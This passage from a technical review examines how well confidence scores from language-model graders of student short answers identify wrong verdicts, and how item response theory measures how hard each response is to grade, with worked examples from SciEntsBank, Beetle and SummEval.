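| Agreement among five votes | 0.229 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.62–0.66 |

Each AUROC range covers the averages for the three datasets. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error on every dataset, for both small and large graders, but it was no better than token probability at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Averaged over the seven graders, both had an AUROC of about 0.61, compared with 0.56 for agreement and 0.5 for guessing. The highest single AUROC was 0.728, for the token probabilities of Qwen3-80B-Instruct on SciEntsBank.

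Stated confidence was not always the best calibrated estimate. For the small graders, token probability had a better Brier score on SciEntsBank and Beetle. In their confidence study, Cong and colleagues found that agreement among repeated verdicts was best calibrated. The ranking of the three estimates probably depends on the grader, the prompt and exactly how each score is defined.

With larger graders, the average calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.197 to 0.142, but token probability became worse calibrated on RiceChem and Beetle. More reasoning made little difference to GPT-OSS-120B's AUROC, which varied by no more than 0.014 on each dataset between the low, medium and high reasoning settings.

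### Unanimous and wrong

Agreement did badly because the votes rarely differed. With 89.5% of verdicts unanimous, average confidence was about 0.97, while average accuracy was 0.74. This gap of 0.23 accounts for almost all of the calibration error.

The unanimous verdicts also included most of the errors. Roughly 10 verdicts in 100 had a split vote and 26 in 100 were wrong, so in at least 15 of those 26 errors all five votes agreed. Even if every split verdict had been wrong, AUROC would have reached only about 0.70.

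### How many verdicts could a school accept?

Suppose a school wants at most 5% of the verdicts it accepts to be wrong. It would accept the most confident verdicts first and stop when the error rate reached 5%. On SciEntsBank, it could accept 11.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts this way. In the study's best run, Llama-3.3-70B with stated confidence, it could accept 19.5%, so a person would still have to mark at least 805 of every 1,000 responses.

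Under a 10% limit, stated confidence let the large graders handle an average of 31% of SciEntsBank responses, 17% of Beetle responses and 4% of RiceChem responses. Agreement let them handle less than 1% of responses on every dataset, because a school has to accept or reject all the unanimous verdicts together, and too many of them are wrong.

Llama-3.3-70B had the best coverage at a 5% error limit, even though GPT-OSS-120B had a lower calibration error (0.081 against 0.117) and a higher AUROC (0.66 against 0.60) on the same data. This can happen because coverage at a strict limit depends only on the most confident verdicts, while the other two measures use all of them. A school choosing a grader should therefore look at coverage at the error rate it can tolerate.

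### The same confidence can mean different things

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also tested whether a confidence score means the same thing for every response. In simplified form, their regression was

accuracy = *a* + *b* × confidence + *c* × feature + *d* × (confidence × feature)

Here *b* measures how steeply accuracy rises with confidence, and *d*, the interaction, measures how much that slope changes as the feature increases. In an invented example where the feature is length, verdicts on short responses are right 70% of the time at a confidence of 0.8 and 85% of the time at 0.9. For long responses, the figures are 76% and 78%. Average accuracy is about the same in both groups, but a teacher can use the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 only for the short responses.

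Features of the response had a significant interaction in 73.3% of tests, compared with 12.4% for features of the question and none for features of the marking criterion. The interactions were two to five times as large for stated confidence as for the other two estimates, so the meaning of stated confidence varied most from case to case, even though it had the best average calibration.

This supports the idea that a confidence score needs to be read alongside the response, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The features came from both the students' answers and the graders' output, and the paper doesn't specify which of these "response-level" covers. If the term includes the length of the grader's explanation, for example, some of the 73.3% has nothing to do with the student.

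Sample size may also explain part of the contrast, because thousands of responses give a regression far more power to detect a small effect than RiceChem's four questions and 27 criteria do. An interaction shows only that confidence works differently for different responses, not that the features themselves can identify errors or that a hybrid score like Cong and colleagues' would catch more of them.

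### Agreement works better when wrong answers differ

Agreement does much better on some tasks where the model writes the answer itself. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school math problems (GSM8K) and Python programming tasks (HumanEval). When the models answered without reasoning, the two best methods overall were Deg and EigV, both from Lin and colleagues. Deg measures the average similarity between the sampled answers, and EigV estimates how many distinct meanings they contain.

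The table shows AUROC for one of the five models, Qwen3-1.7B. The first number in each cell is for answers alone and the second for answers after written reasoning.

| Estimate | Trivia | Math | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigV | 0.70 → 0.84 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 0.50 |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.47 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.57 |

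The jump in math is partly due to the change in the model's ability. Without reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B solved only about 2% of the problems, so there were hardly any right answers to identify. With reasoning, it solved most of them, and EigV separated right answers from wrong ones very well. The programming figures are much less certain, with standard errors around 0.05, because HumanEval has only 164 problems.

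One likely reason agreement reaches 0.88 in math but only about 0.56 in grading is the number of possible answers. A model that fails a math problem can give a different wrong number each time, whereas a grader with two labels has only one wrong label to choose. Even a grader that chose every verdict by coin toss would be unanimous over five votes one time in 16. Real graders are unanimous far more often, so most of their errors seem to come from consistently misreading the response or the criterion.

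Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. On TriviaQA, EigV had an AUROC of 0.84 with Llama 3.2 3B but only 0.57 with the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Ou and colleagues still conclude that the methods did better on average with DeepSeek-V3 on trivia and math, but some of their measures rise with the model's accuracy as well as with the quality of the estimate. For instance, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve was higher for DeepSeek-V3 (0.79) than for Llama (0.75) because DeepSeek-V3 made fewer errors.

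### Knowledge and reasoning

How well an estimate finds errors also depends on the subject of the question. In *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) had four models answer about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subject categories and used the entropy of the answer token to predict errors. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the AUROC was 0.73 in biology and 0.55 in math. Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors on questions that require knowledge but not on those that require reasoning.

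Its other results make that conclusion look too strong. For Qwen 72B, the largest of the four models, AUROC was 0.83 in biology and still 0.73 in math. Phi-4 reached 0.73 only in its best subject, and its AUROC was 0.50 in law, its worst. The researchers also had another model label whether each question needed complex reasoning, and AUROC differed by only 0.03 between the two groups for both Phi-4 and Qwen 72B. It varied far more between models, from 0.52 overall for Mistral to 0.77 for Qwen 72B.

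Sychev and colleagues also asked a separate 123-billion-parameter model how difficult each question was. Its ratings were no better than chance at predicting which questions Phi-4 and Qwen would get wrong (AUROC 0.49), so they could not replace a signal from the models answering the questions.

### Several right answers, or an unclear question

All the tests so far assume that each question has one right answer. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Why Don't You Know?*. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" is of the second kind. They made the vague questions by replacing specific names with vague expressions, and human annotators checked that nobody could answer them without clarification.

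They tested 16 estimates on five models, using the prediction-rejection ratio:

PRR = (*A* − *R*) / (*O* − *R*)

*A* is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, *R* is the area for random rejection, and *O* is the area for a perfect ordering, so a score of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

On single-answer questions, stated confidence scored 0.61, semantic entropy 0.59 and the probability of the whole answer 0.58. On questions with several right answers, the scores fell to 0.26, 0.43 and 0.42. When the researchers mixed the vague questions with the single-answer ones, the scores were 0.42, 0.44 and 0.44. All 16 estimates did worse in both settings than on single-answer questions alone.

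A question with several right answers makes a model look too uncertain. Asked for an animal that lives in the desert, a model might give four suitable animals a probability of 0.25 each. The entropy is then ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and two samples will match only a quarter of the time, even though every answer is right. More generally, *N* equally likely right answers give an entropy of ln *N*.

The estimates showed less uncertainty for vague questions than for wrong answers to clear questions. The models almost never asked for clarification, and usually picked one interpretation and answered it with high probability and good agreement between samples. Stated confidence was the best estimate on vague questions for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B, so some models may be able to detect a vague question even if they don't ask about it.

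Goloburda and colleagues didn't test graders or reasoning models, but student answers can create both problems. A grader may look too uncertain about "By letting it sit in a dish for a day", which could reasonably get either of two labels. It may look too certain about the cup response if it always takes the response to mean evaporation. A measure of how vague the response is could help tell such cases apart.

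### When the correctness measure favors short answers

To test an uncertainty estimate, researchers need a way to decide which answers were right. If the estimate and the correctness measure both favor short answers, the estimate can look good without detecting any real errors.

Suppose the reference answer to the salt question is just "evaporation". One model answers "Evaporation" and another "The water turned into vapor through evaporation", and both are right. A simple overlap measure doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in the two texts, so the short answer scores 1 and the long one 2/8, or 0.25. If a developer counts every score below 0.5 as wrong, the long answer is marked as an error. It also has a lower probability, only because it is longer. If each word is one token with a probability of 0.9, the long answer has a probability of 0.48 and the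 short one 0.9, so the estimate appears to detect an error even though the long answer is correct.

Over many answers, the effect can be large. For example, a model might give 100 short and 100 long answers, with 70 of each correct. If every short answer has a higher probability than every long one, and the probabilities are equal within each group, the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. But if the correctness measure wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.68, higher than any average in the grading table above.

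The grading results don't have this problem, because each verdict is a single word that researchers compare with a human label. Sychev and colleagues largely avoid it too, since their answers are one or two tokens long. Goloburda and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge correctness and checked that the answers to their three kinds of question had similar lengths. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between the settings, but it could still have an effect within each one.

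The bias can also favor long answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an automatic marker that accepts a numerical answer if any number in it is close enough to the right one. A longer answer with more numbers has more chances to pass. Such a marker would make an estimate that favors short answers look worse than it is.

The same marker also rejected right answers that were written differently from the reference, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Of the models' answers it marked wrong, 72% had a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. That share fell to about 50% after a provisional correction of the marking, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from marking errors.

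### Newer models

The graders that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested are much weaker than today's strongest models. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) tested ten commercial models up to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model judged whether a text was faithful to its source and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. With a standard prompt, newer models weren't reliably better calibrated. Calibration error rose from 8.0% for GPT-4o to 12.7% for GPT-5.4, and it also rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.6. It fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, but only from 17.7% to 13.1%.

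Hsiao then added a warning to the prompt that the model had been overconfident in the past, and asked it to argue for both verdicts before choosing one. Calibration error fell for all ten models, to 9.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the improvement came from the warning. The longer prompt lowered balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on faithful texts and accuracy on unfaithful texts) by 1.8 percentage points for the older models and raised it by 0.7 points for the newer ones.

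A warning like this is easy to add and worth trying, but it may only lower a model's stated confidence, which would improve calibration without helping anyone find the wrong verdicts. Hsiao doesn't report AUROC for errors, so we can't tell from the study whether the order of the scores improved.

Token probabilities are often unavailable for these models. According to Hsiao, Claude models have never provided them and Gemini models stopped with 3.0 Pro. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 provide them only in some configurations, and for no more than five tokens at a time.

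Sánchez's study includes even newer models, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. Six models each answered 41 questions three times by searching a collection of invented financial documents. When the collection included irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol got 79% of the answers right and Anthropic's Fable 5 got 78%. GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of at least 90 for 118 of its 123 answers, and 22 of those 118 were wrong. Fable 5 used more of the scale, and was right 89% of the time when its confidence was at least 90 and 65% of the time when it was 80 to 89.

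The AUROC is roughly 0.57 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.70 for Fable 5 when all the scores within each of four confidence bands are treated as equal. These figures rest on only 26 and 23 wrong answers, some of which the flawed marker may have rejected unfairly, and the models were answering questions, not grading. Still, two models with almost the same accuracy can differ considerably in how useful their stated confidence is, so a school would need to test a model's stated confidence on its own marked responses before relying on it.

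## How is the difficulty of grading a response measured, and what goes with it?

A confidence score describes one grader's verdict. To find out whether the response itself is hard to grade, Cong and colleagues gave the same responses to 17 graders and recorded which ones each grader got wrong. If 16 of the 17 mislabel a response, it's probably hard, and if only one does, it's probably easy. But the count also depends on how good the graders are, because a strong panel might correctly grade a response that half of a weak panel mislabels. Item response theory accounts for this by estimating the graders' abilities and the responses' difficulties together, on one scale.

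### The Rasch model

The simplest model of this kind bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

*P*(right) = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

In an exam, θ is a student's ability and *b* is a question's difficulty. Cong and colleagues use θ for the grader's ability and *b* for the difficulty of grading a student's response. They count a verdict as correct if it matches the human label.

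A grader of ability 1 has a 73% chance of a correct verdict on a response of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of a correct verdict by *e* (about 2.72).

Under this model, a more able grader has a better chance of grading any given response correctly, whether it is hard or easy. The model can't represent a grader that does worse than another on easy responses but better on hard ones.

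### When responses share a question

The Rasch model also assumes that abilities and difficulties account for everything the verdicts have in common. This assumption often fails in exams. If six questions concern one reading passage, a student who misreads the passage will probably miss several of them. In 1999, Bradlow, Wainer and Wang called such a group of questions a testlet and added a term for it to the model, as *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) recounts.

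Grading has the same problem. All the responses to the salt question share one reference answer, and a grader that insists on the word "evaporated" could misjudge many of them. Cong and colleagues therefore treat each question as a testlet:

*P*(right) = σ(θ − *b* + *u*)

Here *u* is one grader's deviation on one question. If the grader of ability 1 has a deviation of −1 on the salt question, its chance of correctly grading a response of difficulty 0 drops from 73% to 50%. A deviation of +0.5 would instead raise the chance to 82%.

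*Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) describes testlet terms as an interaction between a person and a cluster of items. The testlet term *u* therefore captures how well a grader does on a question relative to its usual performance, not how hard the question is for all graders. Cong and colleagues enforce this by making the 17 graders' deviations on each question average zero.

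If a question's reference answer is so vague that every grader struggles, *u* can't account for the added difficulty, so *b* rises for all the responses to that question. Equally clear answers to two different questions could therefore have different difficulties. This means *b* measures how hard a response is to grade given its question and reference answer, not just how hard the student's words are to interpret.

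### From verdicts to difficulties

To fit the model, a computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and deviations that make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)] + ½ Σ θ² + ½ Σ *b*² + (5/2) Σ *u*²

For each verdict, *y* is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *p* is the model's probability that it would be right. The first sum is small when the model assigned high probabilities to what happened. The other three sums penalize extreme values. The penalty on *u* is five times as heavy as the others, so only fairly strong evidence will lead to an estimate that a grader is unusually good or bad at one question.

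The penalties keep the scale within reasonable limits by preventing a response that every grader got right from having a difficulty of minus infinity. For 17 graders of average ability with no deviations, the difficulty is about −2.0 if all 17 are right, −0.9 if 13 are right, 0.9 if four are right and 2.0 if none are. Cong and colleagues center abilities and difficulties on zero, so graders and responses can be compared only within one dataset.

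The formula implies that ranking the responses to one question by difficulty is the same as ranking them by how many graders misjudged them. If 13 graders misjudged each of two responses to the salt question, the two have the same difficulty, even if the best 13 graders misjudged one and the worst 13 misjudged the other. Unlike a simple count, the model puts graders and responses on a common scale and allows for graders' strengths and weaknesses on particular questions.

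### A weak panel

The 17 graders are open-weight models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters: four from the Qwen family, three each from Gemma, Phi, Llama and Ministral, and OpenChat-3.5. Each received the question, one reference answer and the student's response, and had to choose one of the five labels. Cong and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that each grader gave one repeatable label per response.

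Most of the panel graded badly. Accuracy ranged from 19.7% (the smallest Qwen model) to 54.6% (Gemma-3-12B) on SciEntsBank and from 26.6% to 57.7% on Beetle, with an average of about 40% on both datasets. About 41% of SciEntsBank responses have the label "correct", so giving every response that label would have been more accurate than eight of the 17 graders.

"Difficult" here means difficult for small models choosing from a short list of labels. Cong and colleagues warn that their scale depends on the set of models, and a set of today's best models might rank the responses quite differently. The scale also counts all mistakes equally, so labeling a partially correct response "correct" counts against the grader as much as labeling it "non-domain".

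### How stable are the estimates?

Cong and colleagues checked the estimates in two ways. In the first, parameter recovery, they treated the fitted abilities, difficulties and deviations as the true values, used them to simulate new right and wrong verdicts, and fitted the model again. After ten rounds, the recovered abilities correlated with the originals at an average of 0.999 on SciEntsBank, and the recovered difficulties at 0.896. The figures for Beetle were almost the same.

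If the model is right, 17 verdicts per response are enough to recover difficulty fairly well. The simulation can't test whether the model is right, because the model itself produced the simulated verdicts.

For the second check, Cong and colleagues used the real verdicts. They split the graders at random into two halves and estimated every response's difficulty from each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.791 on SciEntsBank and 0.786 on Beetle. Each half had only eight or nine graders, so the full panel's estimates should be more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r* / (1 + *r*), is a standard correction for this and gives about 0.88, close to the figure from the simulation.

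Difficulty is therefore fairly reliable across thousands of responses but imprecise for any one of them. In *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability*, Linacre (1994) calculates that estimating an item's difficulty to within one unit, with 95% confidence, takes between 16 and 36 people. The lower figure applies when about half of them get the item right. Linacre's rule of thumb is at least eight right and eight wrong answers. A panel of 17 can meet that only by splitting nine to eight, so the hardest and easiest responses, which are the most interesting, never meet it.

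In the simulations, the typical error was about 0.5. Given the correlation, this implies the difficulties had a standard deviation of about 1.1. A teacher could trust a difference of two units between responses, but not a difference of half a unit.

The split halves also weren't fully independent. A random split usually puts models from the same family in both halves, and related models may behave similarly. Some of the agreement between the halves could therefore come from these similarities rather than from the responses.

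Evidence from other graders suggests that difficulty isn't specific to this panel. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen made 154, 159 and 169 errors on 996 SciEntsBank responses when the researchers reduced their scores to right or wrong. All three models were wrong on 89 of the same responses, which account for more than half of each model's errors. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only about four, so something about those responses, their questions or their human labels must be responsible.

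### What happens on the hardest responses

Cong and colleagues sorted the responses by difficulty into five groups of about equal size and calculated each grader's accuracy in each group. Accuracy fell from each group to the next harder one on both datasets. The table shows the accuracy of five of the graders on SciEntsBank.

| Grader | Accuracy on all responses | Accuracy on the hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|
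| Gemma-3-12B | 54.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.8% | 4.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 49.9% | 5.8% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 44.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9% | 2.1% |

The fall in accuracy from the easiest responses to the hardest is weak evidence that some responses are harder to grade. The hardest responses are defined as the ones that most graders got wrong, so average accuracy on them has to be low. Accuracy would fall even if all responses were equally hard. If 17 graders each had a 40% chance of being right on every response, some responses would collect more errors than others by luck. Sorting the responses by number of errors would then give an accuracy of about 57% in the "easiest" fifth and 24% in the "hardest".

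The real graders' accuracy fell further than that, and luck alone wouldn't make two halves of the panel agree on which responses are hard. The differences between graders are more informative than the overall slope. Qwen3.5-9B was more accurate than OpenChat-3.5 overall, but OpenChat-3.5 was right almost four times as often on the hardest fifth of responses. On the other four fifths, Qwen3.5-9B must have averaged about 62% and OpenChat-3.5 about 52%.

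The Rasch model rules out this kind of crossover, except through chance or deviations on particular questions. Cong and colleagues considered a more flexible model, in which some responses separate good graders from bad ones more sharply than others, but rejected it because it needs an extra number for every response. Even that model couldn't describe a grader that does unusually well on hard responses, because each grader would need its own slope.

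The slopes seem to be a lasting trait of the graders. The rate at which a grader's accuracy fell on SciEntsBank correlated at 0.84 with the rate on Beetle. The published ability estimates correlate at only about 0.60 between the two datasets. OpenChat-3.5, for instance, ranks eighth in ability on SciEntsBank and first on Beetle.

It's less clear that a gentle slope means skill. The hardest responses are those the panel as a whole got wrong, so a grader can do well on them by being unlike the others. If most of the panel rarely uses the label "irrelevant", a grader that uses it freely will correctly label some irrelevant responses that the others got wrong, but it will also mislabel many easier ones. Estimating difficulty from the other 16 graders when testing each grader would at least stop its own errors from influencing the groups it is tested on.

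### The drift toward "partially correct"

As difficulty rose, graders increasingly gave the label "partially correct" to responses that humans had labeled correct, contradictory, irrelevant or non-domain. When a hard response was partially correct, graders often labeled it correct.

Cong and colleagues suggest that graders default to "partially correct" when the evidence is weak or mixed. A grader can use this label to acknowledge that a response is on topic without giving it full marks. However, some of the pattern follows from how the responses are sorted by difficulty. A response whose true label is "partially correct" can't count as hard if most graders give it that label, so the graders' favorite label will look like a mistake on nearly all the hard responses where it appears.

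The rules behind the human labels offer another explanation. Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew (2012), in *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions*, describe how they produced them for SciEntsBank. Earlier annotators had broken each reference answer into facets, each consisting roughly of two key terms and the relation between them, and marked whether the student understood, contradicted or didn't address each one. The rules then worked in this order:

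1. If the student contradicted any facet, the response is contradictory.
2. If the student understood all the facets needed for a valid answer, it is correct.
3. If the student understood only some of them, it is partially correct.
4. If the student understood none, it is irrelevant, unless a person reviewing it decides that it has no subject content at all.

Suppose a student writes that the water evaporated and took the salt with it. Many teachers would call this partially correct, since half of it is right. Under the first rule it is contradictory, because one wrong facet overrides any number of right ones. Beetle also labels an answer contradictory if it has some correct parts and some errors. A grader given only the names of the labels could easily choose "partially correct" for these responses and be marked wrong for misinterpreting the marking scheme rather than the student's answer.

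A similar problem affects correct answers. Dzikovska and colleagues found in 2013 that some responses labeled "correct" left out information that the student had apparently assumed. The labels reflected the teachers' view of what the student understood. A strict grader that compares the text with the reference will mark such a response incomplete.

If unclear labels are part of the cause, clearer instructions should help. Cong and colleagues propose splitting the decision into steps that check whether the response is on topic, says anything right, contradicts the reference and is complete. In the three-model study of SciEntsBank, *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, each model similarly gave separate scores from 0 to 4 for concept coverage, accuracy of relations, completeness of reasoning, avoidance of contradiction and relevance. Contradictory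 responses averaged 1.27, partially correct ones 2.48 and correct ones 3.08. These graders clearly distinguished contradictory from partially correct responses, but the gap between partially correct and correct ones was smaller. The models may also be more capable than Cong and colleagues' panel, so the result can't be credited entirely to separate scoring.

### A wrong label looks like a hard response

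The model cannot distinguish a difficult response from a mislabeled one. When a human label is wrong, better graders disagree with it more often, so the model rates the response as more difficult. If all 17 graders choose the right label, the model records 17 errors and gives the response the highest possible difficulty.

The dish and cup responses to the salt question may be an example. They have different labels, so any grader that treats them alike must be wrong about one.

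Human annotators agreed on 86.2% of SciEntsBank's facet labels, with a kappa of 0.73 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). For Beetle's labels, kappa was 0.69. These figures don't give the share of wrong labels, but even a small share could matter, because mislabeled responses would rank among the hardest to grade. If 5% of labels were wrong and most graders chose the right label for those responses, they could make up a quarter of the hardest fifth.

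A school that sent the hardest responses to a person would catch some of these mislabeled cases, which might help when checking a dataset. In live grading, the responses have no human labels yet, so a school can't calculate the error count or this kind of difficulty. It would have to predict difficulty from things it can measure in advance, such as the wording of the response.

### Twelve features of a response

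Cong and colleagues calculated 12 such features. A second question from SciEntsBank illustrates how they work. It asks how Georgia, who has found a brown mineral and a black one, will know which is harder. The first sentence of the reference answer is "The harder mineral will leave a scratch on the less hard mineral." The second adds that if the black mineral is harder, the brown one will have a scratch. One student wrote, "The harder will leave a scratch on the other."

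The response has nine words, eight of them distinct. Its type–token ratio, a simple measure of lexical variety, is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

The response shares seven of the reference's 15 distinct words, an overlap of 7/15, or 0.47. For pairs of neighboring words, the overlap is 6/22, or 0.27. Both measures divide by the length of the reference, so extra words in a long response don't lower the score.

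**Missing segments.** The program splits the reference at sentence-like punctuation and counts a segment as covered if the response contains at least half of its distinct words. The student used seven of the ten distinct words in the first sentence, so it is covered. The student used only five of the 11 in the second, so it counts as missing. But the second sentence only spells out what the first implies for two particular minerals, so the student left out nothing important.

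To measure **semantic similarity**, a small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. With this measure, a response that says "dried up" can get credit where the reference says "evaporated".

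To measure **isolation**, the program finds the five responses in the dataset whose embeddings are most similar to this one's. If the similarities were 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, the average distance would be 1 − 0.76 = 0.24, and the distance to the nearest response would be 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. The neighbors can come from any question, so a response may look isolated just because few other questions are about its topic.

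Another small model reads the reference and the response and estimates the probabilities that the reference entails the response, contradicts it, or does neither. If these are 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, the margin between entailment and contradiction is 0.50.

In this last test, Cong and colleagues check whether the reference implies the response. "The water was evaporated" would pass because the reference for the salt question says so, even though the student doesn't mention the salt. "The water evaporated in the sun and left the salt" could fail because the reference doesn't mention the sun. So the score mostly shows whether the reference supports what the student wrote, rather than whether the student covered everything in the reference. Dzikovska and colleagues had proposed the opposite test, in which the question and the response together should imply the reference, and this is closer to what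 a teacher wants to know.

### What goes with difficulty

The table shows each feature's value for the scratch response and that feature's correlation with difficulty in the two datasets. The values in italics are invented because they depend on a trained model.

| Feature | Scratch response | SciEntsBank | Beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment by the reference | *0.55* | −0.300 | −0.261 |
| Entailment minus contradiction | *0.50* | −0.291 | −0.235 |
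| Overlap in word pairs | 0.27 | −0.247 | −0.147 |
| Contradiction by the reference | *0.05* | +0.211 | +0.136 |
| Average distance to five nearest responses | *0.24* | +0.206 | +0.210 |
| Semantic similarity to the reference | *0.80* | −0.204 | −0.190 |
| Overlap in words | 0.47 | −0.203 | −0.160 |
| Distance to the nearest response | *0.10* | +0.183 | +0.187 |
| Neither entailment nor contradiction | *0.40* | +0.134 | +0.133 |
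| Missing reference segments | 1 | +0.133 | +0.040 |
| Type–token ratio | 0.89 | +0.010 | −0.055 |
| Length in words | 9 | −0.008 | +0.050 |

Responses tend to be harder to grade when they differ from the reference, seem to contradict it or resemble few other responses. The first ten features are related to difficulty in the same direction in both datasets, which is encouraging because the datasets cover very different subjects.

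The correlations between entailment and difficulty are small. Squaring −0.300 gives 0.09, so entailment accounts for about 9% of the variance in difficulty on SciEntsBank, and for about 7% on Beetle. Noise in the difficulty estimates doesn't explain this, because if their reliability is 0.88, perfect estimates would strengthen the −0.300 correlation only to about −0.32.

Suppose a school picked out the fifth of responses with the lowest entailment. With a correlation of 0.3, and if both measures followed bell curves, about a third of those responses would be among the hardest fifth to grade, compared with a fifth if the school picked at random.

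Combining features should explain more of the difficulty, but the 9% explained by one feature can't be added to the 4% explained by another, because the features overlap. The four entailment and contradiction features all come from the same three probabilities, and a response that shares many words with the reference usually has a similar embedding. Cong and colleagues report each feature's correlation separately, so their study doesn't show how much of the difficulty all 12 would explain together.

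Answer length has almost no relation to difficulty in SciEntsBank and Beetle. In *Determinants of grader agreement*, Padó and Padó (2021) found that length did matter for human graders. In tests of subject knowledge, an increase of one standard deviation in length cut the odds that two people gave the same short answer the same grade by about a third. Answers in SciEntsBank and Beetle are usually only a sentence or two long, so their length may not vary enough to matter. Length also had no significant effect in the collection with the shortest answers that Padó and Padó studied.

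In the same analysis, people agreed less on answers that were unlike the other answers to the same question, which fits the result for isolation. They agreed more on correct answers than on incorrect ones, and on simple recall questions the odds of agreement were about three times as high for correct answers. Padó and Padó think this is because graders can compare an answer with a model right answer but have no similar list of wrong ones.

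That raises a problem for the correlations in the table, because many of the features also indicate whether a response is correct. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, a simple measure of word overlap, which uses no language model, separated correct SciEntsBank responses from the rest with an AUROC of 0.74. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.59. If the panel finds correct responses easier to grade, overlap will correlate negatively with difficulty even if it has no effect on how hard a response is to grade.

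Correctness alone could explain the correlation of −0.2 that Cong and colleagues found between word overlap and difficulty on SciEntsBank. An overlap measure with an AUROC of 0.74 has a correlation of about 0.4 with whether a response is correct. If correctness has a correlation of −0.5 with difficulty, which is only an assumption, the product of the two is −0.2. Calculating the correlations separately for each human label would help test this explanation. If low overlap still went with high difficulty among correct responses, a teacher would have better reason to think that unusual wording was the problem.

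## Are the responses that are hard for models also hard for people?

The short answers that score highest on the difficulty scale may be hard for anyone to grade, or only for small models like those on the panel. SciEntsBank and Beetle have only one human label per response, so they can't be used to tell which. Cong and colleagues therefore compared people with models on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries that several people rated independently.

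Cong and colleagues used 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems produced from the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: coherence (how well the summary's sentences fit together), consistency (whether the article supports the summary's claims), fluency (the quality of its sentences), and relevance (whether it picks out the important content). The researchers then had 17 small models, from the same families as before, rate the summaries on that scale.

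A summary has no single correct rating, so errors couldn't be counted as they were for student answers. The measure for summaries was how far the ratings were from a statistical model's predictions.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The basic Rasch model predicts right and wrong verdicts from ability and difficulty. The many-facet version predicts ratings, and it can include anything that systematically raises or lowers them. Cong and colleagues used this form:

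ln [*P*(*c* + 1) / *P*(*c*)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives a summary the rating *c* + 1 rather than *c*. On the right, θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the rater's severity, and δ is the severity of the dimension, which is higher if good ratings on it are rare. The threshold τ_c is how hard it is to get from rating *c* to *c* + 1.

Suppose the four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the dimension's severity is 0, and a summary has a quality of 1. For a rater of severity 0, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a 4 is about 1.65 times as likely as a 3. For a stricter rater of severity 0.5, the two ratings are equally likely. The log-odds for all pairs of neighboring ratings together determine the probability of each rating. The expected rating is the average of the ratings, weighted by these probabilities.

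Residual hardness is the average distance between the actual and expected ratings:

*H* = (1/*n*) Σ |actual rating − expected rating|

The sum is over the *n* raters. The table shows the calculation for the summary above, with three invented raters and two equally severe dimensions.

| Rater | Severity | Expected rating | Coherence rating | Consistency rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −0.5 | 4.22 | 4 | 5 |
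| Average | 0 | 3.87 | 4 | 2 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 3.46 | 3 | 5 |
| **Residual hardness** | | | **0.27** | **1.40** |

The coherence ratings are close to the Rasch model's predictions, but the consistency ratings aren't, perhaps because the average rater noticed a false claim that the other two missed.

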